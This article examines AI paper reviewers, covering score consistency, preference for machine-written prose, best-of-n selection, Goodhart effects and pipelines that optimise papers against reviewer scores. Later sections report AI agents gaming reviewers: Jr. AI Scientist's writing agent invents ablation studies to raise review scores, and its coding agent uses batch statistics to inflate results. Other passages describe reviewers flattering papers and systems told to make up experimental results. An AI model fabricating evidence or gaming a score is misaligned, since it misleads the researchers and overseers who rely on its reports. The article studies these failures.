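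AI reviewers also repeat each other more than people do when they review the same paper. The average embedding similarity of two reviews of one paper was 0.882 for AI reviewers and 0.811 for people. Embedding similarity depends on style as well as content, so counting shared criticisms shows the repetition more clearly. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points and two humans on 3%. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found the same pattern in reviews submitted to real conferences, where two reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited repeated more of each other's criticisms than two unflagged reviews did.

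AI-generated reviews resemble each other more than other reviews do, but the difference is smaller in real reviews than in simulations. Among the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.486 between AI-generated reviews of different papers and 0.467 between the other reviews. Reviewers who submitted AI-generated reviews probably used different models and prompts, and some of the other reviews may also have been written with AI help.

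Much of the useful information in a model's reading of a paper can be lost on the rating scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on about 230 papers. With an acceptance threshold of 6, its decisions had a kappa of 0.046, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a threshold set to match the real rejection rate, kappa rose to 0.288. The scores were the same in both cases, but nearly all were too high for a threshold of 6 to separate the papers. Averaging several runs made the scores less noisy but barely changed kappa at the threshold of 6.

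Newer models have a similar problem. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the models' ratings predicted decisions about as well as chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. When the models gave percentiles instead, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.72. Moving a threshold can't change an AUC, so here the percentiles contained information about the papers' order that the ratings had lost.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the review template also strongly influences how consistent an AI reviewer's scores are with human ones. The scores from its own system, which used a template not tied to any conference, correlated with human reviewers at least as well as the system's accept-or-reject predictions did.

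### The same paper, reviewed ten times

An AI reviewer can also give the same paper different scores. A team led by Zongrui Yang at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study by Voss (2026), the most consistent model was GPT-6-Sol, which gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

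Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If nine runs give a paper a 6 and the tenth gives it a 7, the paper fails, although two runs picked at random would agree 80% of the time. All ten scores stayed within one point of each other for between 91.5% and 100% of papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* compared only two runs, and its two most consistent reviewers changed their rating for 5% and 6% of the papers when asked only for a rating.

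Some models score the same paper much more consistently than others. In *PaperScorer*, GPT-5.4 was almost deterministic, unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each of its models review ten papers ten times and found that scores typically varied by about 0.5 to 1.24 points around a paper's average, depending on the model. This variation matters most when many papers are near the acceptance threshold, where one point can change the decision.

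A reviewer can be consistent without being very useful. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, had two models grade 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. The team chose GPT-6 Astra as its judge because its decisions were more reproducible. GPT-6 Astra let no submission past the first two of the benchmark's tests, which is partly why its later decisions never changed.

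### A simulated conference with invented results

People wrote most of the papers in the studies discussed so far. An AI scientist pipeline, however, sends its reviewer papers written by a model, which the reviewer may treat differently. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-REVal* by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics, extracted keywords from them, and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same subjects.

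The writing system searched the literature, chose an idea and planned experiments but never ran them. To save time, Li and colleagues had the model predict the results and write them up as if they were real. The reviewer, based on DeepSeek-R1, simulated three referees, a reply from the authors, a second round of scores and an area chair. Each paper's final score was the average of the seven scores this produced, and a paper with 6 or more counted as accepted.

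| | Human-written papers | Machine-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Won against the other paper on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The remaining 8% of pairs were ties. A difference of less than 0.3 points in the average score led to a difference of 29 percentage points in acceptance, because so many scores were close to the threshold. Such clustering is a known feature of AgentReview, the software that runs the simulated conference. *Beyond Imitation* also notes that AgentReview's scores vary little from paper to paper.

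The reviewer came from the same family of models that wrote the machine-written papers, so it might have favored text like its own. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with other models on three of the topics. ChatGPT-4o gave the machine-written papers 6.17 and the human-written ones 5.99, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave them 6.21 and 5.86. A preference for text from the same model family therefore can't fully explain the higher scores for machine-written papers.

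The team had first tested the reviewer on 100 human-written papers, where it predicted 73.7% of decisions correctly and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores. That correlation is much higher than the 0.15 that Baumann and colleagues found, but these papers were easier to separate because all the rejected ones had official scores of 4 or lower and all the accepted ones had 6 or higher. Leaving out papers with scores in between raises both accuracy and correlation.

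Li and colleagues tested whether the machine-written papers were really better by asking people to compare 15 pairs without telling them which paper was machine-written. The researchers picked the pairs in which the machine-written paper had the biggest lead. Two people judged each pair. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

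These percentages correspond to 17 judgements against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team also picked the pairs with the biggest gaps, which makes it more likely that the AI reviewer had overrated the paper it preferred. But the team removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers to hide their origin, which probably made those papers look worse. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper before. The comparison shows no sign that people shared the AI reviewer's preference, but it is too small to establish that they had the opposite one.

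### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, provided a larger human check on AI-written papers. It required an AI system as first author of every paper and used AI reviewers for the first round. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* gives the total as 314. The conference accepted 48 papers.

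GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the 253 complete papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.

| AI reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models used the same prompt, which the organisers had adjusted using ICLR papers to bring the AI scores closer to human ones. The models' average scores were still almost two points apart on a six-point scale. The AI reviewers agreed somewhat on which papers were better. The correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.48, almost the same as the 0.49 that Baumann and colleagues found on human-written papers.

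The published distances also give a rough idea of how the experts scored the papers. If Gemini's scores were almost always above the human ones, as its high average suggests, the experts' average can't have been much higher than 3.3, because 6 minus 2.73 is 3.27. The AI reviewers had selected these 79 papers for an average of at least 4.0, so the experts seem to have rated them clearly lower than the AI panel did. Agent Laboratory also reports that people scored its pipeline's papers lower than AI reviewers did.

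The distances don't show whether an AI reviewer put the papers in the right order. A model that gave every paper a 3 could still come close to the human scores. Because no expert scored the other 174 complete papers, nobody knows how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

The organisers found flattery in some of the AI reviews, especially Gemini's. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer wrote that the experiments looked either unfinished or cherry-picked. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who also reviewed submissions, told Science News that the papers she read were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important." An AI reviewer that mostly looks for errors and omissions would find it hard to penalise papers for that.

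### Familiar style or clearer writing?

The higher scores in LLM-REVal have two obvious explanations. AI reviewers may prefer prose that resembles language models' output, whatever its quality, or the machine-written papers may really have been clearer.

Li and colleagues favour the first explanation. They had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the wording but keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase close to the gap between human-written and machine-written papers in the main experiment. Baumann and colleagues also raised AI review scores by having a model rewrite papers. But polishing is supposed to make writing clearer, so a higher score fits both explanations. To separate them, human reviewers would also have to score the original and polished versions. If only the AI scores rose, clarity would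 be an unlikely cause.

Measurements of the text give some support to the style explanation. The machine-written papers in LLM-REVal had shorter sentences but longer and more complex words. They were harder to read on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. They scored 13.3, and the human-written papers scored 11.5.

Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes an analysis of 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Submissions that used AI more heavily had lower readability and were rejected more often. But readability formulas mostly count syllables and words, and don't measure how well an argument is organised. The analysis also found that AI-heavy prose hedged less and was more specific, which some readers would call clearer.

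Content may also matter. In LLM-REVal, human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "failure", while machine-written papers with such words scored higher. Li and colleagues attribute this to framing, since the machine-written abstracts stayed positive in tone even on negative subjects. The invented results could also have affected the scores. A model that predicts its results can make them fit the paper's argument, whereas real experiments often produce exceptions that need explaining. A reviewer that checks neither code nor data could mistake the tidier results for better research.

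Reviews of real submissions show the opposite pattern. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 scored fully human-written papers about one point higher than fully AI-generated ones, and that scores fell steadily as the share of AI text in a paper rose. AI reviewers may still prefer machine-written prose, since the AI-generated submissions could have been weak enough to score lower despite a bonus for style.

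AI reviewers can also seem to favour AI-written papers even if they ignore style entirely. This can happen if they are especially lenient towards weak papers and more of the weak papers are AI-written. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, and they describe the interaction they first saw as only apparent. Polishing tests avoid this problem because they compare two versions of the same paper, and they are the best evidence so far that wording alone can raise an AI reviewer's score. In LLM-REVal the increase was a quarter of a point, much less than the difference between one AI reviewer and another.

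## What does picking the highest-scoring papers do to their quality?

Even an AI reviewer that ranks papers poorly can help a pipeline that writes them cheaply, because the pipeline can use the scores to choose which papers to keep. It can keep every paper above an acceptance threshold, or write a batch and keep only the highest-scoring paper. Either way, the average quality of the papers it keeps rises as long as better papers tend to score higher. The size of the increase depends on how common good papers were before selection and how closely the score follows quality.

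### When good papers are rare

The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR 2025 accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. It is therefore 1.6 times as likely to accept an acceptable paper as an unacceptable one (0.83 divided by 0.52). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a paper it accepts is acceptable are 1.6 times the odds for the whole pool. A human committee with the error rates of the NeurIPS 2021 experiment would multiply those odds by 2.8.

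| Acceptable papers in the pool (base rate) | Among the Automated Reviewer's acceptances | Among a human committee's acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 56% | 69% |
| 10% | 15% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

If ten of 1,000 papers were good, the reviewer would accept about eight of them, along with about 515 bad ones. That would roughly halve the number of papers while losing about two good ones, which is useful if a person then reads the accepted papers. A human committee would accept only about 170 bad papers but would reject half of the good ones.

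Nobody seems to have measured what share of a pipeline's papers are good. Yamada and colleagues picked three papers from a larger set of drafts to send to the workshop, and judged that none of the three met the bar for ICLR's main conference. By that standard, the share is probably low.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's error rates on human-written papers apply to machine-written ones. If the reviewer still accepted 83% of good machine-written papers but only 5% of bad ones, 14% of the papers it accepted from the pool with 1% good papers would be good, instead of 1.6%. If it accepts bad machine-written papers more often than bad human-written ones, the 1.6% figure is too high.

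### A filter for mathematical proofs

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical example from Google DeepMind. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. The team ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database still listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia includes a verifier, a language model component that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

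The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, cut these to 27, and specialists then examined the 27. The team left out 12 ambiguous answers and graded the other 200:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
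| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier was probably much stricter than the Automated Reviewer. If Aletheia produced one answer per problem and all 488 discarded answers were wrong, the verifier's false positive rate was 22%, compared with 52% for the Automated Reviewer. The verifier's rate would be higher if some of the discarded answers were right. More than two thirds of the answers it passed were still wrong, because so few of the 700 were right.

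The 50 technically correct answers failed in a different way. Many solved a trivial version of the problem, because Aletheia had misread a term or the published statement contained a mistake. The verifier could check every step of such a proof correctly and still pass a worthless answer. Of the 13 answers that did address the intended problem, eight were to problems already solved in the literature and five seemed new. The team had counted nine as new before it finished its literature search and consulted outside experts. The experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

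Proofs should be easier to check than machine learning papers. A proof is either valid or not, and a complete one contains everything an expert needs to check it. Mathematicians can even translate a proof into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Experimental papers have no equivalent. They describe experiments but don't contain them, so the text can be consistent even when the code is wrong. How much the result matters is also a question of degree.

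Formal checking has limits too. As Feng and colleagues point out, only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, and a formal check can't establish whether the statement is what Erdős meant or whether someone proved it decades ago. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that uses formal proofs, mentions the alternative, an evaluation of ordinary-language proofs in which two or three expert referees reviewed each of 39 submissions by hand.

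The 2025 figures probably understate what current systems can do. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published a verification of the argument the same day. A better generator produces a larger share of good papers, so the papers any filter accepts are more likely to be good, though in this case people still did the checking.

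### Picking the best of twenty

A pipeline that needs only one paper can skip the threshold and pick the paper with the highest score, which is called best-of-*n* selection. We can estimate the chosen paper's quality with a simple statistical model in which scores and quality each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We also assume that they are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and their relationship is linear, with correlation *r*. The expected quality of a paper with score *s* is then *r* × *s*.

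Because *r* is below 1, a paper with an outstanding score is usually less outstanding in quality. Its high score comes partly from quality and partly from errors in its favour, and picking the top score selects for both. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

The table uses two values of *r*. The lower, 0.15, is the correlation between AI and human scores that Baumann and colleagues measured on ICLR submissions. The higher, 0.57, comes from the research on revising papers covered in the next section.

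| Papers written | Expected top score | Expected quality of that paper, *r* = 0.15 | Expected quality of that paper, *r* = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.49 | 1.85 |

With 20 papers and the weaker reviewer, the top-scoring paper's expected quality is only 0.28 standard deviations above average, higher than the quality of about 61% of the batch. The paper has a roughly 39% chance of being below average. With the stronger reviewer, the top-scoring paper's expected quality is higher than the quality of about 86% of the batch, and its chance of being below average falls to about 11%.

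Selection still helps in this model, because the expected quality of the top-scoring paper keeps rising with the number of papers as long as *r* is positive. But the gains shrink quickly. At $15 a paper, a batch of 20 costs $300. With the weaker reviewer, going from 20 papers to 1,000 would cost another $14,700 and raise expected quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. A better reviewer helps far more than a bigger batch. Picking the better of two papers at *r* = 0.57 gives a higher expected quality than picking the best of 20 at *r* = 0.15.

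The base rate also limits best-of-n selection. Suppose only the top 1% of a pipeline's papers are acceptable. Under the same assumptions, the best-scoring paper of 20 is acceptable about 2% of the time at *r* = 0.15 and 7.5% of the time at *r* = 0.57. Even a perfect reviewer would pick an acceptable paper only 18% of the time, because most batches of 20 wouldn't contain one.

The true value of *r* for a pipeline could be higher or lower than 0.15. That figure measures agreement with human scores, which are themselves noisy. If quality means the average score from a very large group of reviewers, correcting for this noise raises *r* to about 0.24 and the gain from choosing among 20 papers to about 0.45. But papers from a single pipeline probably vary less in quality than conference submissions, and a narrower range usually lowers the correlation.

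### What the template-based runs scored

The AI Scientist's template-based runs provide real batches to compare with the model. In each run, the pipeline started from about 50 ideas and lost some of them to failed experiments or papers that didn't compile. Yamada and colleagues report the following scores from the 2026 reviewer:

| Model that wrote the papers | Diffusion: papers, average, best | Language modelling: papers, average, best | Grokking: papers, average, best |
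|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37, 2.97, 4 | 19, 2.89, 3 | 25, 3.4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 16, 2.81, 3 | 15, 2.60, 3 | 12, 2.67, 3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 28, 2.61, 3 | 19, 2.63, 3 | 32, 2.81, 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20, 1.3, 2 | 19, 1.16, 2 | 27, 1.11, 2 |

The highest score in the table is a 5, a borderline accept, for one of Claude's grokking papers. That is 1.6 points above the average of its batch. If the average is right and quality varies as much as the scores do, the model predicts that this paper deserves about 4.3 at *r* = 0.57 and about 3.6 at *r* = 0.15. Both are closer to a borderline reject than to a borderline accept.

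In other batches, picking the highest-scoring papers hardly narrows the field. Claude's 19 language modelling papers averaged 2.89, with a best score of 3. If the scores are whole numbers, as on the NeurIPS form, at least 17 of the 19 papers must have tied for the top score. The reviewer's scores could rule out one or two papers, but a pipeline would have to choose among the rest at random or by something other than the overall score.

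Regression toward the mean would account for part of the drop in the best diffusion score, from 6 in 2024 to 4 in 2026. The 2024 reviewer's top paper scored 2.2 points above the average of Claude's batch. In 2026, no paper in nearly the same batch scored more than about 1 point above the average, so the 2024 top paper lost at least half of its lead if it was still in the batch. The 2026 reviewer may also use a narrower range of scores, which would shrink every lead.

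Something similar happened to StyleFusion, a language modelling paper that the 2024 reviewer gave a 5. Lu and colleagues picked it as a highlight but suspected that its method worked partly because it made the model bigger. The 2026 reviewer gave no language modelling paper more than a 3. These comparisons are possible because the 2026 reviewer was held out, meaning it played no part in choosing the 2024 favourites. The score used to select a paper is a poor estimate of its quality, because selecting for high scores favours papers that were scored too high by mistake.

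### Several reviews with the same blind spot

One remedy is to collect more reviews of each paper and average their scores. A score can be modeled as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality, an error that all the reviewers share, and an error specific to one review. Averaging *M* reviews divides the variance of the review-specific errors by *M* but does not change the shared error.

Repeated review would help a lot if reviewers' errors were independent. In a pool with 1% good papers, a paper accepted by ten reviewers as accurate as the Automated Reviewer would have about an even chance of being good, though requiring all ten acceptances would reject about 84% of the good papers. In reality, a second reviewer tends to accept the same bad papers as the first. When The AI Scientist merged five reviews from the same model, the false positive rate fell only from 0.45 to 0.42.

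Using different models helps somewhat more than rerunning one model, because different models share fewer errors. But in Baumann and colleagues' study, the two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with people's scores. Averaging any number of reviewers with those correlations could raise the correlation with people to at most about 0.21 (0.15 divided by the square root of 0.49). Best-of-20 selection would then gain about 0.4 standard deviations instead of 0.28. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a panel's chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially with its size if the reviewers err independently, but its own panel of three OpenAI models still accepted many papers with fabricated results.

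### When the score becomes the target

The relation between score and quality can weaken or even reverse as the pipeline selects harder, although the best-of-n model treats it as fixed. This is the Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

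The regressional variant is the regression toward the mean in the calculations above. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise and conclude that no imperfect measure can avoid the effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, considers it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. For a reviewer, the correction is to multiply each standardised score by *r*. This makes expectations realistic but doesn't find a better paper, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the same paper on top.

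In the extremal variant, selection reaches papers unlike those on which the correlation was measured. The AI Scientist's language modelling runs contain a likely example. A language model has to predict text it hasn't seen, but some of the pipeline's experiments accidentally leaked the coming text into the input, which made the results look excellent. A paper about such an experiment can get a top score because of the leak.

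Even a few such papers can undo the benefit of a large batch. Suppose 1% of a pipeline's papers contain an error that always earns the top score, and that these papers are otherwise average. At *r* = 0.57, the winner's expected quality is 0.87 for a batch of 20, 0.52 for a batch of 100 and almost 0 for a batch of 1,000, which nearly always contains a paper with the error. Without those papers, the winner's expected quality for a batch of 1,000 would be 1.85.

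*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a more general version. When the difference between measure and goal follows a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. So the correlation between scores and quality over a whole set of papers isn't enough to judge a reviewer that will be used to pick only the top few, because its rare, large errors matter more.

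The causal variant occurs when the pipeline changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, careful researchers may tend both to write clearly and to run sound experiments, which would make clear prose a fair sign of a sound paper. A pipeline that polishes the prose makes a paper clearer without making its experiments any sounder. If polishing raises some scores more than others, best-of-n selection favours the papers that gained the most from it.

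In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form of it with a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Training a writing model on a reviewer's score creates a similar incentive.

Researchers measured this effect in language models before AI scientist pipelines existed. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. The team then optimised answers for a proxy's score, either by picking the highest-scoring answer from several or by training the language model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then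 fell. With larger proxies, the gold score rose further before it fell.

The experiment supports the general shape of the curve, but it doesn't show where quality would peak in a paper pipeline, because its gold standard was itself a model and its task was answering short prompts. The study also warns against extrapolating from its curves, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and more capable ones might.

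## What happened when systems rewrote papers, or trained on them, to raise a reviewer's score?

The chatbot experiment had a gold score that showed when the proxy stopped being reliable. AI scientist pipelines that optimise for a reviewer's score usually have no such check while they run. Their developers can only check afterwards, by giving the papers to people or to a held-out reviewer. Human readers have scored the finished papers much lower than the reviewer that the pipelines optimised for. It is harder to tell how much of that gap the optimisation caused, because AI reviewers often overrate complete papers that nobody has optimised.

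### Choosing among edits

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a person's research idea into code and a report, using model-generated scores to guide both. While working on the code, it keeps a small collection of its highest-scoring programs. It picks one at random, edits or rewrites it, and runs the result. If the program works, a language model scores it from 0 to 1 on how closely the code and its output follow the research plan. The best new program replaces the lowest-scoring one in the collection, and the pipeline prompts a model to reflect on how to raise the score.

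The pipeline writes the report in a similar loop. It sets up a skeleton of eight sections, fills it in and edits it line by line, accepting an edit only if the document still compiles. An adapted version of The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer scores the drafts along the way. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which presents a later system built on Agent Laboratory, describes both scores as reward functions that guide the work.

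Once the report is complete, three simulated referees review it, and the pipeline either stops or returns to planning, experiments or interpretation. The reviews can lead to new experiments as well as new wording, but with GPT-4o, writing the report accounted for $1.73 of the $2.33 total cost per paper, and running the experiments for $0.18.

Schmidgall and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory by having it write a paper on each of five questions with each of three OpenAI models. Ten PhD students then reviewed three papers each. The automated reviewer gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, slightly above the 5.85 average for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024. The students gave them an average of 3.8, about two points below that average.

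| Model that wrote the papers | Automated reviewer | PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |

The automated scores and the students' scores rank the models in opposite orders, so anyone choosing a model by its automated score would have picked the one whose papers the students liked least. With five papers per model and differences this small, the reversal could be due to chance.

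The team didn't test a version of the pipeline without the reviewer, so the 2.3-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the optimisation. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored even ordinary conference submissions three points higher than people did. One comparison does suggest that the loop inflated the scores. Schmidgall and colleagues found their own reports less satisfying than The AI Scientist's papers and the figures in them poorer, yet the reports scored higher.

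Human guidance helped a little. When researchers gave feedback at each stage, outside reviewers rated the papers 4.38 on average, about 0.6 higher than the unguided ones. Quality ratings rose by 0.75 on a four-point scale, but contribution ratings rose by only 0.03.

### Training on the reviewer's rankings

The score in Agent Laboratory affects only the paper in progress. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used scores to change the writing model itself. They first trained a reviewer, CycleReviewer, on about 4,200 papers from ICLR 2024 and their human reviews. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, starting with the harshest, and averages their overall scores.

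On papers it had not trained on, CycleReviewer matched 74% of the conference's decisions. Its scores were 0.92 points from the human average, while a single human reviewer's score was 1.16 points from the average of the others. Being closer to the average doesn't show that CycleReviewer is better at spotting the best papers.

The writing model, CycleResearcher, first learned from more than 12,000 papers accepted at major conferences. The team then trained it with preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of answers, one better and one worse:

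1. The team collects the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine learning papers. CycleResearcher writes three different papers from each list.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The highest-scoring paper becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. The team discards the third.
4. Training makes the preferred paper more probable relative to the rejected one.
5. The updated model writes new papers, and the cycle repeats. To limit overfitting, each round uses only a third of the data.

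The method, called SimPO, assigns a value to each paper *y* written from references *x*:

*v*(*y*) = (*β* / |*y*|) × log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model would write that paper, |*y*| is the paper's length and *β* is a constant. Dividing by length makes long and short papers comparable. The loss for each pair, which training tries to reduce, is:

−log *σ*(*v*(preferred) − *v*(rejected) − *γ*)

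The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *γ* is a margin by which the preferred paper should win. Weng and colleagues add a term that keeps the preferred paper's probability high in absolute terms. Without that term, the model repeated itself and made serious errors, and the average score CycleReviewer gave its papers fell to 4.91.

The reviewer's scores only decide which paper counts as preferred, so a lead of a tenth of a point has the same effect as a lead of three points. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for best-of-n selection, the highest-scoring of three papers is actually better than the lowest-scoring one 78% of the time if scores and quality correlate at 0.57, and 57% of the time if they correlate at 0.15. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident claims, pushes the model in the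 same direction every time.

None of the papers reported real experiments. Weng and colleagues state that they required the model to make up its results to speed up training. The training could therefore reward results for looking convincing but not for being true.

On CycleReviewer's scale, preference training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Writing 100 papers and keeping the best raised it further to 7.02, a gain about seven times as large. The model with 123 billion parameters averaged 5.15, lower than the 5.36 of the 12-billion-parameter model and slightly below the 5.24 that CycleReviewer gave to human preprints.

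The team also had three natural language processing researchers each review and score ten best-of-100 papers from CycleResearcher and ten from The AI Scientist.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, no selection | 5.36 | not rated |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 (ICLR 2024) |

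CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, while the human scores were 1.6 points below. The experts scored CycleResearcher's papers 1.2 points higher than The AI Scientist's. CycleReviewer's gap between the two systems was 1.05 points before selection and 2.7 points afterwards. The experts' gap is close to the one before selection, so keeping the best of 100 may have added little that they valued.

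That is only a hint, because the experts rated no unselected papers and may have used the scale differently. CycleResearcher also had an advantage in the comparison, because it could invent results that suited its argument, while The AI Scientist had to report the results of experiments it ran.

### Inventing the experiments a reviewer asked for

Pipelines that run real experiments can invent results too. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Tokyo system that starts with a published paper and its code, as a new student might. It looks for a weakness in the method, proposes an improvement and tests variants until one beats the original. A writing agent then drafts a paper and revises it three times. Some of the feedback comes from the AI reviewers in both versions of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o.

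When a reviewer complained about too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some for the next draft, and the review score went up. Asking for missing evidence is part of a reviewer's job, but these reviewers had only the manuscript and could not reliably distinguish an invented ablation from a real one. Miyai and colleagues conclude that feedback can become a major source of fabrication.

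The team tried two remedies. They explicitly told the agent not to invent data or results, and they gave it clear, structured summaries of the experiments that had actually been run. The summaries mattered more, because the agent kept inventing results despite the ban unless it had enough real ones to report. Neither remedy solved the problem, and at least two of the three papers the team released describe minor experiments that never happened.

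The pressure to beat the original method also produced false gains in the experiments. One of the starting papers is about images that belong to none of the classes a model knows. The standard test code processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches, and the coding agent often added calculations that used the statistics of a whole batch. Because each batch contained only one kind of image, these statistics differed between the two kinds, and the method appeared to work better than it would on a mixed stream of images. Here too, the agent kept making changes until a number improved, although the number was not an AI reviewer's score.

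For the final evaluation, Miyai and colleagues used a held-out reviewer called DeepReviewer. The system had produced 18 papers, six for each starting paper, and DeepReviewer gave them an average score of 5.30. An author who knew the subject read the papers, results and code, and chose one paper from each group for release. Those three averaged 5.75.

This selection raised the average score even though the author wasn't selecting for it, which suggests that the author's judgement partly matched DeepReviewer's scores. The two differed among the highest-scoring papers, however. In one group, the author chose a paper that scored 6 over papers that scored 6.25 and 6.5, which turned out to contain more invented numbers and claims. A pipeline that kept the highest-scoring paper would have released one of them.

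DeepReviewer also provides an outside check on CycleResearcher. It gave six of that system's public papers an average score of 3.92, and ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist an average of 3.30. CycleResearcher's lead was 0.62 points, down from 1.05 under its own reviewer. The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples are small and the public papers may not be typical.

By the same measure, Jr. AI Scientist did much better than both, although starting from a strong human paper and working code must have helped. The Agents4Science conference rejected papers from an earlier version of the system. The AI reviewers there praised the ablation studies but objected that the gains over the original methods were small and that the papers included no comparisons with other methods.

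Agents don't always respond to pressure by inventing evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking in two case studies, defining it as deceiving a verifier into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or run analyses until something looked significant. Some of the study's collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was a bit like reward hacking. Two cases can't establish how often agents fabricate results.

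### Five rounds of revision

The most thorough test of revision comes from *AppliedScientist*, whose agent can rerun and extend a paper's experiments. The team started with 30 human-written ICLR papers with public code, of which the conference had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted five. In each round, the agent receives the latest manuscript, the code and a review. It edits the code, runs experiments and rewrites the paper, but must keep its central idea. An AI reviewer then searches the literature and reviews the new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores, and its review guides the next round. The original paper is labeled V0 and the final version V5.

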